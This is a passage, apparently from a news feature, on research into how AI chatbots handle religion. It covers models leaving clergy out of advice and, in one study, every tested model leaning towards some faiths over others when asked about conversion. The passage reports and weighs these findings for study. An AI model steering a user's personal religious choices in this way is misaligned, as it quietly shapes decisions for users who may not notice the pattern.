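| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

David Wingate, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University, said the models encouraged people to talk to parents, teachers, friends and therapists, but not to a pastor, rabbi or imam.

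Boettcher worried mainly about what a machine might tell people, but these results suggest it can also influence them by leaving religion out. By his definition, religious information can't become knowledge if it never reaches anyone. But the gap doesn't prove the models are biased against religion. Even on grief, raters did not call for religion in about four ratings in ten, so a chatbot that always mentioned it would often be unwelcome.

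The consortium's findings on conversion are closer to the danger he described. Someone who asks a chatbot about changing religion wants guidance on a very personal decision, and every model tested leaned towards some faiths and away from others. A user can't notice that pattern from one conversation, and a deferential user is unlikely to look for it. But the consortium measured what models wrote, and it is still unclear how many people act on such answers. Finding out would take something like the long-term study Boettcher proposed.
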